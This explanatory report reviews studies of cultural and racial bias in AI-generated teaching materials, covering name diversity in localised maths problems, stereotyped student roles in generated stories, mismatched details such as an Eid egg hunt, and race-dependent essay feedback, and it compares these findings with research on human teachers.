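$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

Here *p* is each item's share of the total, and the sum runs over all the items. Eight equally common names give an entropy of 3 bits, and two give 1 bit. If every child has the same name, the entropy is zero. Losing one bit is equivalent to halving the number of equally common items.

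For the imaginary foods in the previous section, with tacos at 30%, tamales at 20% and so on, the entropy is 2.9 bits, the same as for seven or eight equally common foods. It falls to 2.0 bits, or about four foods, at a temperature of 0.5, and to zero at a temperature of zero.

Suchdev and Lovato calculated how much the entropy of each category changed when a model adapted the original English problems. For personal names, entropy fell by an average of 2.64 bits, which is equivalent to cutting the number of equally common names to about a sixth.

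Small samples make entropy look too low because they miss rare items. The standard correction, Miller–Madow, adds a little for each distinct item found, or about a quarter of a bit for eight names in 20 problems. With this correction, the average drop in entropy across all categories was slightly larger (0.25 bits instead of 0.21), so small samples don't seem to explain the drop. But 82% of comparisons based on five or fewer items showed no change, against 6% of those based on more than 20, so no change in a small category isn't evidence that the model kept its variety.

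Translation may also distort the result. To compare seven languages, Suchdev and Lovato translated every item back into English with Google Translate. If the translation turned two local breads into "bread", the measured variety would fall even though the student's version still had both. This is less of a worry for personal names, which had the largest drop.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether an item is right for the culture. Eight equally common Italian names would score 3 bits in a set of problems for Pakistan, and an egg hunt at Eid would raise the score if no other problem had one. Low entropy is a fault only where real life is varied. If every price in a Pakistani worksheet is in rupees, the entropy of the currency is zero, which is what a Pakistani teacher would want.

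### What a model replaces and what it keeps

Suchdev and Lovato also wanted to know which details models treat as cultural. They labelled each one as localised (replaced with a local equivalent), preserved, generalised, changed into a different type of thing, or missing. Adaptation balance is the share localised minus the share preserved:

$$B = P(\text{localised}) - P(\text{preserved})$$

It runs from +1, when the models always replace a type of detail, to −1, when they always keep it. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, pooled over all seven languages:

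| Type of detail | Localised | Preserved | Anything else | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 95.7% | 4.1% | 0.2% | +0.92 |
| Sports and games | 41.7% | 46.4% | 11.9% | −0.05 |
| Mythical characters | 14.3% | 14.3% | 71.4% | 0 |
| Cooking methods | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

A balance near zero can mean different things. The models replaced about as many sports and games as they kept. They neither replaced nor kept any of the cooking methods, and instead made each one vaguer, changed it to a different kind of detail or left it out. Listing all five shares would distinguish these cases. Some scores also rest on very little data, since a type of detail that occurs once in the original problems gives just 21 observations, all versions of the same problem.

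By design, the labels do not record whether a replacement was suitable. When a model changed dollar prices to taka, the currency of Bangladesh, for Bengali-speaking students in India, the dollar still counted as localised. A high balance means that a model often changes a type of detail, though its replacements may be wrong.

### Caricature

Some differences between lessons are what the teacher asked for, so a useful measure would separate a lesson that draws on a student's culture from one that is mostly about the culture. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang proposed a similar test for models that imitate members of a group. They define a caricature as text that is recognisably about the group and exaggerates the group's traits to the detriment of the topic.

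To apply the test to lessons, a researcher would need three sets of text: fractions lessons for a Mexican American student, fractions lessons for any student, and text about a Mexican American student with no topic given. The researcher first trains a classifier to separate the two sets of lessons. If it does no better than chance, naming the ethnicity made no detectable difference. The researcher then finds the words that best distinguish the text about the student from the ordinary fractions lessons, and uses them to build a scale from "all topic" to "all identity". The lessons for the Mexican American student are caricatures if the classifier can tell them from the ordinary lessons and they fall towards the identity end of the scale.

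When Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way, caricature was most common for political and marginalised groups and for general, uncontroversial topics. They used imitation forum posts and interview answers, so the result may not apply to worksheets.

The "identity" end of the scale comes from the model's own writing about the group, so the test measures how closely a lesson resembles the model's portrayal of Mexican Americans, accurate or not. A history lesson about Mexican American farm workers would probably score high for good reasons, while a worksheet that is too easy could score low.

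### Ratings by members of the group

None of these calculations can show whether a lesson seems authentic or demeaning, so researchers have to ask people who know the culture. Suchdev and Lovato plan to survey native speakers of all seven languages about the quality of the language, the cultural fit and whether the reasoning was preserved.

So far, their study has labels from two annotators, who agreed on 91% of a sample of 966 items. Some agreement happens by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

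$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The kappa was 0.859, where anything above 0.8 is conventionally very good, and it implies that chance alone would have produced about 36% agreement. But the highest kappa for any language, 0.909, was for Bengali, which neither annotator speaks. They worked partly from the English back-translations and asked colleagues about ambiguous cases, so their close agreement could come from sharing the same limited view of the material.

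Tan and colleagues interpreted each word together, discussing disagreements until they reached a consensus. This probably caught careless readings, but it left no record of where they differed. The three researchers describe themselves as female, White and Asian, and acknowledge that they don't share many of the identities in their prompts.

For a question like "Is this demeaning?", disagreement may be the most informative result. Suppose ten Mexican American parents rate the taco problem from 1 (demeaning) to 5 (welcome). If five choose 1 and five choose 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had chosen 3, which hides the fact that half of them objected. A majority vote has a similar flaw, because if one objector switched to 5, the problem would count as welcome despite the four remaining objections. It would be more useful to publish the full distribution of ratings, along with what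 parents who gave similar ratings have in common. For example, those who grew up in Mexico might like the problem, while those born in Chicago might have seen too many like it.

Researchers still have to decide how many objections are too many, and they can't settle that with statistics. Small panels also give imprecise estimates. If three parents out of ten object, the true share among all such parents could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

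Even a large panel can only judge whether a problem is acceptable to people in the group, so the girl who films skateboarders would have to judge for herself whether it suits her.

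## Stories and maths problems written for cultural groups

A model can stereotype an ethnic group in a story even when the teacher's request doesn't mention ethnicity. If she asks for a story about a strong student helping a weak one, the model has to name both students, and across thousands of stories the names it chooses for each role can follow an ethnic pattern.

### Star students and struggling students

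*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 very short stories between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, all since replaced. *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms* (Vassel, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the 150,000 stories set in classrooms. The prompts for these stories did not mention race. Half the stories came from prompts asking for an American student who excels in one of 15 subjects, and the other half from prompts asking for "an American star student who mentors a struggling student".

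The researchers inferred race from first names, using records of 27 million Florida voters who had reported their own race. Of the voters called Sarah, 74.9% were White, so they counted each Sarah in a story as 74.9% of a White character and divided the rest among other groups. The Florida records have no Middle Eastern category, so the researchers used Wikipedia biographies for names like Ahmed.

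These are the classroom counts for some of the most common names, over all five models:

| Name | Most likely group | Excels (no second student) | Star | Struggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Hispanic | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Hispanic | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |
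| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 |

In the models' stories, Maria was the struggling student 37 times as often as the star, and Juan 184 times as often. Sarah and John were stars nearly twice as often as they struggled. Amari and Priya are exceptions only because of PaLM 2, which wrote every story in which they were stars.

Some of the published ratios are far larger, and I would put less weight on them.

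In a short version of the study, published in October 2025 and based on the same 2023 stories, Shieh and colleagues highlight that Claude 2.0 cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. Because that ratio depends on a single star story, one more would have halved it.

The share of stories in which a name appears in a given role is a steadier measure. Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the 75,000 stories with a star and a struggling student. A teacher who generated 30 of these stories could expect Maria to be the struggling student in five or six, but would need about 200 to expect one with Maria as the star.

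The models' failure to cast Hispanic students as successful seems to be a larger distortion than how often they cast them as struggling. Maria and Juan together made up only 0.5% of the stars, compared with 21% of the struggling students. More than a quarter of American public school students are Hispanic, so the 21% wouldn't be remarkable by itself, although other Hispanic names would add to it.

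The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It calls only the star "American", so a model could infer that the other student comes from somewhere else. The star also comes first, and a model might give its default name to the first character and then choose a contrasting one for the second. Calling both students American and reversing their order would test these possibilities. The wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because the name Maria was also rare in the stories about a single student who excels.

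### Erasure, subordination and stereotyping

Vassel and colleagues identify three kinds of harm in these stories. Erasure is the absence or near absence of a group. Subordination is giving a group's members the lower-status role, as with Maria and Juan. Stereotyping concerns how the stories portray the characters.

Native Americans are the clearest case of erasure. Only 47 of the 150,000 classroom stories used the term "Native American", and more than three quarters of those treated Native Americans as a historical topic for other students to learn about. Stories that did include a Native American student tended to present the student's success as an anomaly. In one ChatGPT 4 story, a boy called Ben "defied stereotypes" by being good at economics.

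Counting a term misses any Native American student whom the story never labels, but a reader couldn't identify that student either. The few labelled characters fit the earlier point about markedness, because the models mentioned the group mostly when it was the subject of the story.

White characters were the largest group for every model. They made up at least 71% of characters in stories without a lower-status role, compared with about 59% of the US population. But in the classroom stories, the "neutral" prompts, which had no lower-status role, all asked for a student who excels. The shortage of other groups in those stories could therefore be another sign that the models associate success with White names, rather than a general tendency to leave other groups out.

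The most common stereotype for Hispanic, Asian and Middle Eastern characters was the perpetual foreigner, someone who never quite belongs in America. In a Claude 2.0 story, Maria has recently moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, even though Spanish is her first language, so John, the star of the class, tutors her. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed is a "cantankerous" student from Cairo who has trouble with both English and engineering.

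A single story like this can be defensible, because some children do speak a language at home without reading or writing it well, and a teacher might want a story about one of them. Such stories become a problem when repeated, because a class that reads many of them will keep seeing Hispanic students who need help from someone called John or Sarah. Vassel and colleagues call that pattern the "white savior" stereotype.

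Vassel and colleagues also report stereotypes about who is good at science, but the evidence is mixed. Of 68 stories about Priya, 46 were set in science, technology, engineering or maths classes. Only five of the 15 subjects were in those fields, so chance would have produced about 23. The excess fits the stereotype of Asian students as naturally good at maths. The researchers also treat Maria's 30% share in these subjects as under-representation, although an even spread would give 33%. The problem with Maria's stories was the role she played, and the subject made little difference.

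Readers can infer little from the printed examples about how often stereotypes appear. Vassel and colleagues chose the most egregious stories, while Shieh and colleagues looked for representative ones. Neither team showed the stories to students. Both base their case for psychological harm on earlier experiments in which reminding people of a stereotype about their group affected how they performed.

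Nobody seems to have repeated the star-and-struggling test on current models. In the closest newer work, StereoTales, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 open-ended stories by 23 leading models in ten languages. They found that harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region, and that the models adapted them to the language of the prompt. A model that looks fair in English may therefore stereotype a different group when a teacher asks for a story in Spanish. Newer models also still have strong defaults when nobody specifies a character. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes a test of six leading models on stories about animals, but the test covered gender, not ethnicity.

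It is reasonable to expect some pattern in the names current models use, but the 2023 ratios are not a reliable guide to its size.

### Sixty maths problems in seven languages

Suchdev and Lovato's audit is the most detailed study of what language models change in maths problems when a request names a culture.

They started with GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that researchers use to test language models. They picked 60 problems from it that together contained 52 kinds of cultural detail, such as foods, sports and names, so these problems probably contain more cultural detail than an ordinary worksheet.

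Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in their mid-2025 versions, each adapted every problem into seven languages. The Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali versions were for students in India, the Sindhi and Urdu versions for students in Pakistan, and the Sicilian and Italian versions for students in Italy. Suchdev and Lovato asked each model to act as an elementary school maths teacher in the country, translate the problem, and adapt it to "the cultural context" of students there, without specifying which details to change. They tried only this one prompt, so they can't tell whether a more specific request would have avoided the problems they found.

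The result was 1,260 adapted problems. In these, they coded what had happened to 6,489 details, including the ones that the models left alone.

All three models made the same type of change (or all kept the detail) in 62.5% of cases. Both the type of change and the resulting word matched in only 33.5%. For example, all three might replace "Sarah" with an Italian name, but one might use Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara.

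When the three models took the same type of action, they used the same word 53.7% of the time. That figure includes details that all three kept, where the words match automatically, so the models must have agreed on substitutes even less often.

Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision, because a teacher who switches models also changes the names, foods and places that her students encounter. The agreement rates are weak support for this, because each model adapted each problem only once per language, at a temperature that leaves some randomness in its choices. Claude might pick Giulia in one run and Chiara in the next. To separate differences between models from this randomness, researchers would need to run each model several times and measure how often its choices change.

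The tendencies that held in all seven languages give better support. Claude replaced the most details, GPT-4.1 kept the most, and Gemini was the most likely to replace a detail with a different kind of thing. A teacher who wanted to keep most of the original problem would have had some reason to prefer GPT-4.1.

Although the models disagreed with one another, each drew on a narrow set of substitutes. This reduced variety by 0.06 to 0.30 bits across the 21 combinations of language and model, and the drop was statistically significant in 19 of them.

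Personal names account for about half of the average drop if the 26 categories of detail are weighted equally. The drop was largest for the two Pakistani languages, partly because their variety of money terms fell sharply, by about 0.9 bits. That isn't necessarily a fault, since prices in Pakistan are all in rupees.

### The Eid egg hunt

The egg hunt at Eid, mentioned earlier, comes from the Urdu and Sindhi versions of one problem. The models seem to have treated the holiday and the activity as separate details. They replaced Easter with Eid, the obvious choice for Pakistan, where most people are Muslim, but kept the egg hunt, apparently because the phrase doesn't name a religion.

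The two details only made sense together, although each choice looks sensible by itself and the arithmetic still works because the children still have eggs to count. A teacher in Pakistan might have replaced both by having the children count their *Eidi*, the small gifts of money that adults give them at Eid. To do the same, the model would have to identify what children count at this festival, and then perhaps choose new numbers.

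The coding system can't detect this kind of mistake because it doesn't measure whether a replacement was appropriate. Swapping Easter for Eid counts as localised whether or not the other details fit. Suchdev and Lovato found the egg hunt by reading the problems, and they don't report how many others had details that clashed. The example therefore shows that these models could make such a mistake, but not how often.

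### Taka for Bengali speakers in India

Suchdev and Lovato's other main example is money. The prompt said the Bengali-speaking students were in India, where the currency is the rupee. In 77 of 101 currency items (76.2%), the models wrote "taka", the currency of Bangladesh. The Hindi versions used rupees every time. Suchdev and Lovato conclude that the models associated Bengali with Bangladesh and did not use the country given in the prompt.

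Most of these cases probably aren't mistakes. Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee "taka", and the Bengali text on Indian banknotes uses that word, so a pencil that costs ten taka wouldn't seem foreign to a child in Kolkata.

The Bangladeshi currency sign (৳) would be a real error, because Indian prices use ₹. Suchdev and Lovato give a single figure that covers both the word and the sign. Across all seven languages, however, the models replaced a currency symbol with another symbol only 29% of the time. They often wrote out a word instead, as when "$" became "euro" in a Sicilian problem. Most of the 77 items therefore probably used the word "taka", which is correct in both countries.

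An English back-translation could easily contain "taka" whichever country the problem was set in, so the annotators, who don't know Bengali, may not have recognised this as an ambiguous case to ask colleagues about.

A problem in which the model replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh, is better evidence that it confused India and Bangladesh. But Rabindranath Tagore wrote the song decades before Bangladesh existed, and many Bengalis in India know it. A native speaker from West Bengal could say whether it seems odd in a maths problem.

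### Why names change and grade levels don't

The models replaced 94% of currency names and 87% of foods, nearly as often as they replaced personal names. But they kept 99% of the words for a participant's role, such as "student". Suchdev and Lovato report that the models never changed terms like "third-graders", although an Italian child would be in *terza elementare*, a Pakistani child in Class 3 and an Indian child in Standard 3.

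The researchers see this as a preference for surface culture over deeper structures such as the school system. They didn't test what causes it, but a few explanations are plausible.

Names, foods and currencies are strongly tied to particular places in the training text, which may be one reason models adapt them more readily than terms like "third grade". "Dollars" and "Sarah" suggest an English-speaking country, and both have well-known Pakistani or Italian equivalents. American writers rarely point out that "third grade" is an American term, so a model is less likely to adapt it.

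Names are also easy to replace, since changing Sharon to Carmela doesn't affect the rest of the problem. But adapting a school setting properly could mean changing the children's ages, the subjects they take or the time of year they have exams.

The way teachers adapt problems may also influence how models do it. Suchdev and Lovato cite earlier research in which teachers changed the names, settings, foods, family references and celebrations in word problems. If the adapted problems in the training text mostly change these details, a model asked to adapt a problem will probably do the same.

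The result for grade levels may also be partly an artefact of back-translation. The natural English translation of *terza elementare* is "third grade", so if a model had used the correct Italian term, the back-translation could have matched the original and the annotators might have coded the detail as preserved. Checking the Italian text would show whether this happened.

A grade label is a fairly mild example of deep culture, and Claude's Sicilian version of the tooth fairy problem is a better one. Sharon became Carmela and her dollars became euros, but the problem still assumed that a child gets paid for losing teeth, and at the same rates. That assumption may be fine in Sicily, but a model that mostly looks for words to replace would miss cases where it doesn't fit.

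### Asking for culture without naming one

Some teachers ask for "culturally responsive" material without saying which culture they have in mind. Lucy, August and colleagues (2024) found this in *MathFish* while studying whether generated maths problems matched American curriculum standards. They asked six teachers to write the kind of prompt they would use, and turned these into ten templates. Three templates were for culturally responsive or "culturally competent" problems. One described a class with many nationalities, races, languages and family structures, but none of the three named a specific group.

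GPT-4, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B then wrote 300 problems from the templates, and sixteen teachers experienced in reviewing curricula judged them. Some teachers found the cultural content shallow, such as activities about "celebrating diversity". One objected that the request for cultural responsiveness had produced an African village, which "doesn't seem truly culturally relevant to most students in the US."

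The prompt hadn't mentioned Africa, so the village suggests that the model associated "culture" with something far from an ordinary American classroom. The word "culturally" seems to work as a label, like "traditional" in models' descriptions of non-Western foods, even when it isn't attached to any group.

Lucy and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have been underspecified, and that teachers might have to explain the context they teach in. That seems right, because a prompt that describes a class only as diverse contains no information about what the students do at weekends.

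These comments are useful early examples, but they can't show how common the problem was, because the teachers were asked to judge the mathematics and volunteered their remarks about culture. Fourteen of the sixteen teachers were White and two were Black, so few of them could say how the problems would seem to the groups portrayed in them. All three models are now several generations old.

### Choosing names from a list

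Giving the model fewer choices can also reduce these problems. In *Bridging the Culture Gap*, Azime, Belay and colleagues (2025) built a system that adapts maths problems into 18 languages used in Africa. They built it to test and train language models, but a company that produces worksheets could use the same method.

Volunteers first made lists of personal names, organisations and currencies for each language. They chose names that suit any gender, so that a substitution wouldn't clash with a pronoun. The system then works through each problem in several steps:

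1. It starts with the English problem and an ordinary translation of it.
2. A language model picks out the personal names, organisations and currencies in the English version.
3. The system looks up replacements in the volunteers' lists and puts them into the English text.
4. The model translates the altered English text, using the original problem and its translation as an example to follow.
5. Automatic checks confirm that the old names are gone, the new ones are present, and the result closely matches the ordinary translation in length and wording. If a check fails, the system returns the ordinary translation.

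Azime and colleagues compared the system with simply asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to localise the problem. Three annotators judged the results, and the system produced more valid adaptations. Without the lists, Gemini often returned a plain translation that kept the English names. The system also made mistakes, especially with organisations named after people. It could treat "Dr. Wertz's School" as a person, or replace the school with a different kind of organisation.

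The lists could also make the names more varied. If the system picks at random from a long list, the number of different names depends on what the volunteers supplied rather than on which name the model is most likely to generate.

However, the system avoids mistakes like the Eid egg hunt mainly by leaving holidays unchanged. A problem about an Easter egg hunt would keep the hunt and give the child who finds the eggs a local name. Azime and colleagues also chose not to replace foods and animals, because doing so tended to produce sentences that made no sense in context.

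Even a correct replacement can make a problem unrealistic. In the paper's Swahili example, Mandy owes Benedict $100 and agrees to pay 2% interest a month for three months. In the adapted version, Camari owes Julani 100 shillings on the same terms. That is worth less than a US dollar in Kenya and only a few cents in Tanzania, and hardly anyone would arrange a three-month loan with interest for so little. A realistic number of shillings would fix the story but give students larger numbers to work with.

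Azime and colleagues recommend that people adapt the problems wherever there is money for it. They also want more problems based on a community's everyday activities, instead of existing problems with the names changed. For the loan problem, that would mean finding out how people in the community lend each other money and basing the question on that.

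## Feedback on student writing when the student's race is stated

A teacher's request for a new maths problem may give only the student's grade and ethnicity, but a request for feedback on an essay also includes the student's writing. If two students hand in the same essay, their race is a poor reason to give them different advice.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models change their feedback when told a student's race. They used 600 essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about whether to make community service compulsory, and half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars is natural. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to act as a middle school English teacher, pick out passages and comment on each one. They sent every essay once with no description of the student and once with each of 12 descriptions. Four of these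 were racial, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" and "The student is White." Across the four models, the racial descriptions and the version with no description account for 12,000 sets of comments.

The request was for feedback that would "best address the student's needs". A model could reasonably treat a label that follows this phrase as information about those needs, so the wording may have increased the effect. But such wording is probably not unusual for a tool that offers personalised feedback.

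### What changed with each label

With the "Black" label, the models gave more praise, referred more often to the student's own experience, and tended to treat the student as a leader or an agent of social change. GPT-3.5-turbo asked one student to consider how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Words like "excellent", "powerful" and "systemic" were more common than in feedback for the "White" label, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" were less common.

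The "Hispanic" label led to more comments about correct English, culture and family. Llama 3.3 70B wrote, "Remember to use standard English spelling and grammar to convey your argument effectively." When a student mentioned having other important things to do, GPT-4o suggested family responsibilities as an example. Seven of the words that best distinguished feedback with this label, including "vocabulary" and "verb", were also among the top 20 for students described as English language learners. The "Asian" list shared two words with the English learner list, and the "Black" list shared none. The models seem to have treated "Hispanic" partly as a sign that the student was still learning English.

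For students labelled Asian, the feedback put more emphasis on respect, education and academic polish. GPT-4o told one to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". It gave a student labelled Hispanic the same correction, but the reason was to keep the writing formal and correct in English. Both corrections were right, but the explanations relied on stereotypes.

Students labelled White got more comments about argument and evidence. GPT-3.5-turbo advised one of them to avoid the first person: "Focus on presenting factual evidence to support your claim instead of personal opinion."

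To measure these shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated what percentage of the feedback consisted of each label's 20 most distinctive words:

| Word list | No label | Label for that group | "White" label | Rise with the group's own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 180% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 118% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 59% |

Of all the labels they tried, "Black" and "Hispanic" caused the largest proportional increases. They report this for racial labels in general, but describing a student as having a learning disability roughly doubled the use of that label's words, a bigger rise than for "Asian". In percentage points, the labels "unmotivated" and "English language learner" had about twice the effect of the racial ones.

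### Why "White" raised identity language too

The "White" label increased the use of words from all three lists, by 34%, 18% and 13%. This effect is probably real, because the researchers chose words that were rarer with the "White" label than with the others, and any luck in that choice would have made the "White" figures too low.

Tan and colleagues think that any racial label prompts some language about identity. This fits the earlier point about markedness. People seldom mention that someone is White unless they are writing about race, so a request that mentions it may lead the model to use some of the vocabulary of that subject, such as "diverse" and "perspective".

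Any personal detail might also have had some effect. The "Black" list includes "personal", "experience" and "great", which a model might use more often if told that the student plays the piano. Adding an irrelevant label like that to the test would show how much of the rise is due to race.

All three lists also include "diverse", "perspective", "responsibility", "polished" and "value" (or "values"), so about a quarter of each list seems to reflect having any label other than "White", rather than a particular group.

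### Excess praise and withheld criticism

Tan and colleagues name two harms that these differences could cause. Positive feedback bias is giving one group more praise than another for the same work, and feedback withholding bias is giving that group less criticism. They conclude that students labelled Black, Hispanic or Asian experienced both.

There is good evidence of extra praise for the "Black" label, whose list includes "great" and "excellent". The "Asian" list also includes "great". But the "Hispanic" list has no clear word of praise, since "polished" mostly appeared in advice about how the writing should sound. The paper also says that feedback for Black students assumed limited English. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were less common in feedback for Black students than for White students.

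It is hard to tell from word frequencies whether a model has withheld criticism. Suppose a model gives one student 100 words of criticism that include the word "evidence" five times, and gives another student the same criticism plus 25 words of praise. "Evidence" makes up 5% of the first student's feedback and 4% of the second's, although both received the same criticism. Counting the critical comments in each set of feedback would settle the question, but Tan and colleagues didn't do that.

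Both terms come from research on people. In *Feedback to Minorities* (Harber, 1998), White undergraduates were less critical of an essay when they thought a Black student had written it. *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (Harber, Gorman and colleagues, 2012) repeated the test with working teachers. In that study, 113 White middle and high school teachers commented on a deliberately poor essay, believing the student would read their comments (Rutgers, *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?*). The teachers inferred the student's race from a name (Education Week, 2012). They gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the writer was Latino. They did the same when they thought the writer was Black, but only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators.

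*Non-communicated judgements of, versus feedback on, students' essays* (Nishen and Kessels, 2022) reviews this research and describes a Canadian experiment that measured praise and criticism separately. University students praised Indigenous and White writers about equally, but criticised the Indigenous writers less. In Harber's studies, the bias affected comments on an essay's content but not on its grammar. Harber attributes this to White people's worry about seeming prejudiced. Calling an argument weak is a matter of judgement and might look like prejudice, whereas correcting spelling means applying clear rules.

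*The conflicted language of interracial feedback* (Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2019) provides the closest human parallel to the models' wording. White undergraduates gave more explicit praise to a supposedly Black writer than to a White one, and used simpler vocabulary, more personal pronouns and more positive emotion words. The models' "Black" list likewise includes praise words and the pronouns "we" and "our".

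A review of this work, *The model of threat-infused intergroup feedback*, calls the bias "reliable and enduring", but some studies found no sign of it. In *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias*, examiners in undergraduate clinical exams gave Asian and White students equally negative feedback. Nishen and Kessels asked 132 German trainee teachers to comment on essays supposedly by students with and without a Turkish background. The trainees were kinder to the student with a Turkish background even when only the researchers would read their comments, so worry about the student's reaction can't be the whole reason for the bias. In earlier German experiments, by contrast, trainees gave such students lower grades for essays in which they counted the same number of errors.

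In a University of Southern California study published in October 2026, Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian asked 963 American teachers for written feedback on a student's maths work. The work was always the same, but the race and gender of the student in the accompanying photograph varied. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the teachers to emphasise high standards and the student's potential to meet them.

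In *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?* (Pedro, 2026), 38.6% of the feedback written with the extra instruction mentioned both strengths and weaknesses, compared with 26.4% without it. Positive comments about mathematical ability rose from 2.1% to 8.1%. But negative comments also rose, from 0.5% to 2.7% for ability and from 0.5% to 2.8% for effort. Negative comments about ability increased for both Black and White girls. White boys were the only group for whom negative comments about effort didn't rise significantly.

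Evaristo (2026) notes in the university's announcement, *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations*, that these differences are small. They also don't match Harber's pattern, because the instruction led teachers to criticise Black girls' ability more often. Teachers may respond differently to maths than to essays, or to a photograph than to a name.

Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". That is plausible for the "Black" label, where the models' language resembles that of the undergraduates Reeves and colleagues studied. But training models not to offend people could also have made them more flattering, and the study's results fit either cause. Tan's explanation fits the "Hispanic" label less well, because Harber's teachers were lenient with Latino students, whereas the models seem to have given them extra advice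 about English. That advice looks more like a stereotype about Hispanic students than an attempt to avoid seeming prejudiced.

None of this shows whether a model is more or less biased than a teacher. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same essays and the same information about the students.

### Names, essay topics and old models

A teacher is more likely to paste in an essay with a name at the top than to state the student's race. Tan and colleagues therefore also ran the test with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily in place of the labels. Black names raised the use of words from the "Black" list, but the effects of names were smaller and less consistent than those of labels, and often hard to separate from noise. The results for explicit labels are therefore relevant mainly to tools that copy a student's race from school records.

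The weaker effects of names could still matter. Names that weren't White or weren't male slightly increased the use of words from the lists for unmotivated students and students with learning disabilities, which include "try", "let's" and "easier". A teacher would probably notice a comment about young Black leaders but could easily miss a slightly simpler and more coaxing tone.

Subtle cues, such as a name, may also have different effects from explicit labels, not just weaker ones. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) changed words such as "he" to "she" within student essays, which shifted the feedback from every model tested. Essays with female cues often got more direct orders, while those with male cues got suggestions like "You could develop..." But when Tan and colleagues stated the student's gender, the hedged words "consider" and "may" were more common in feedback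 for girls. The two studies used different measures and models, so the disagreement may have several causes.

The essay topics also influenced the results. The top words for identity labels overlapped by only 24–38% between the two halves of the essays. "Responsibility" is on the lists for Black, Hispanic, Asian and female students, and a letter about compulsory community service could easily prompt that word. Some of the comments about leadership and family may also depend on that topic. Models might still bring up identity in feedback on a history essay or a lab report, but with different words.

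Tan also argues that labels can outweigh the quality of the writing. In the paper, the labels' effects were often about ten times as large as those of the student's true characteristics or the essay's features. However, the researchers measured these effects with word lists they had built to distinguish the labels, which gave the labels a large advantage. A fairer comparison would also include words that distinguish feedback on good essays from feedback on poor ones.

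The models Tan and colleagues used in 2025 were already old. The most blatant comments quoted in the paper came mostly from GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI first offered to developers in 2023. GPT-4o's comments were generally subtler. This suggests that newer models might make fewer remarks about "young Black leaders" while still differing in what they praise and correct depending on the student's race, though a few quotations can't establish a trend. Tan and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models get larger and their designs improve, citing evidence of biased word associations across several generations of models, but they haven't tested this prediction on feedback from current models.

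### Whether some of the changes could be good teaching

Different feedback isn't necessarily worse, and the version for White students isn't an ideal for all students. Tan told The Hechinger Report that even the unlabelled feedback was rather discouraging and focused on corrections, so more encouragement might have improved it.

*Breaking the cycle of mistrust* (Yeager et al., 2014) studied "wise feedback", in which a teacher criticizes a student's work while saying that the teacher has high standards and believes the student can meet them. Seventh-graders who got this feedback were more likely to submit a revised essay in one experiment and wrote better final drafts in another. The effects were generally stronger for African American students, particularly those who distrusted their school.

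But wise feedback adds encouragement to criticism. If the models replaced criticism with praise for Black students, they left out half of what Yeager et al. tested. Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish* similarly argues that supportive language can accompany useful advice but shouldn't be all a student gets. Tanya Baker, who directs the National Writing Project, told The Hechinger Report that she worried Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

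Some of the individual comments also seem like good advice for the right essay. GPT-4o told a Black-labelled student that a personal story was powerful and suggested connecting it to other people's experiences. Students were asked to support their position in the community service letter with examples, so this advice could help anyone who had included such a story. If so, steering White students away from personal experience in the same letter would also be a mistake.

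Other comments don't suit the assignment at all. Students had to use information from an article to show that a landform on Mars was natural, and their cultural background has no bearing on that. Yet GPT-3.5-turbo told a student labelled Hispanic that "your perspective and cultural background may shape how you view this discovery", apparently referring to the landform.

Advice about English is harder to judge. A student who is learning the language may well need help with verb tenses, and a teacher would be right to offer it. But a model can find those errors in the essay without knowing the student's ethnicity. The "Hispanic" label adds nothing if the student makes no such errors, and if the student does make them, it may draw attention away from the essay's argument.

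Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, accepts that a teacher who knows a student well might reasonably begin with encouragement, concentrate on grammar or refer to the student's culture. That teacher decides case by case, whereas the models applied similar patterns to everyone with the same label. This is a good reason to distrust the patterns, but no student read the feedback, so the study can't show whether it made anyone's writing better or worse.

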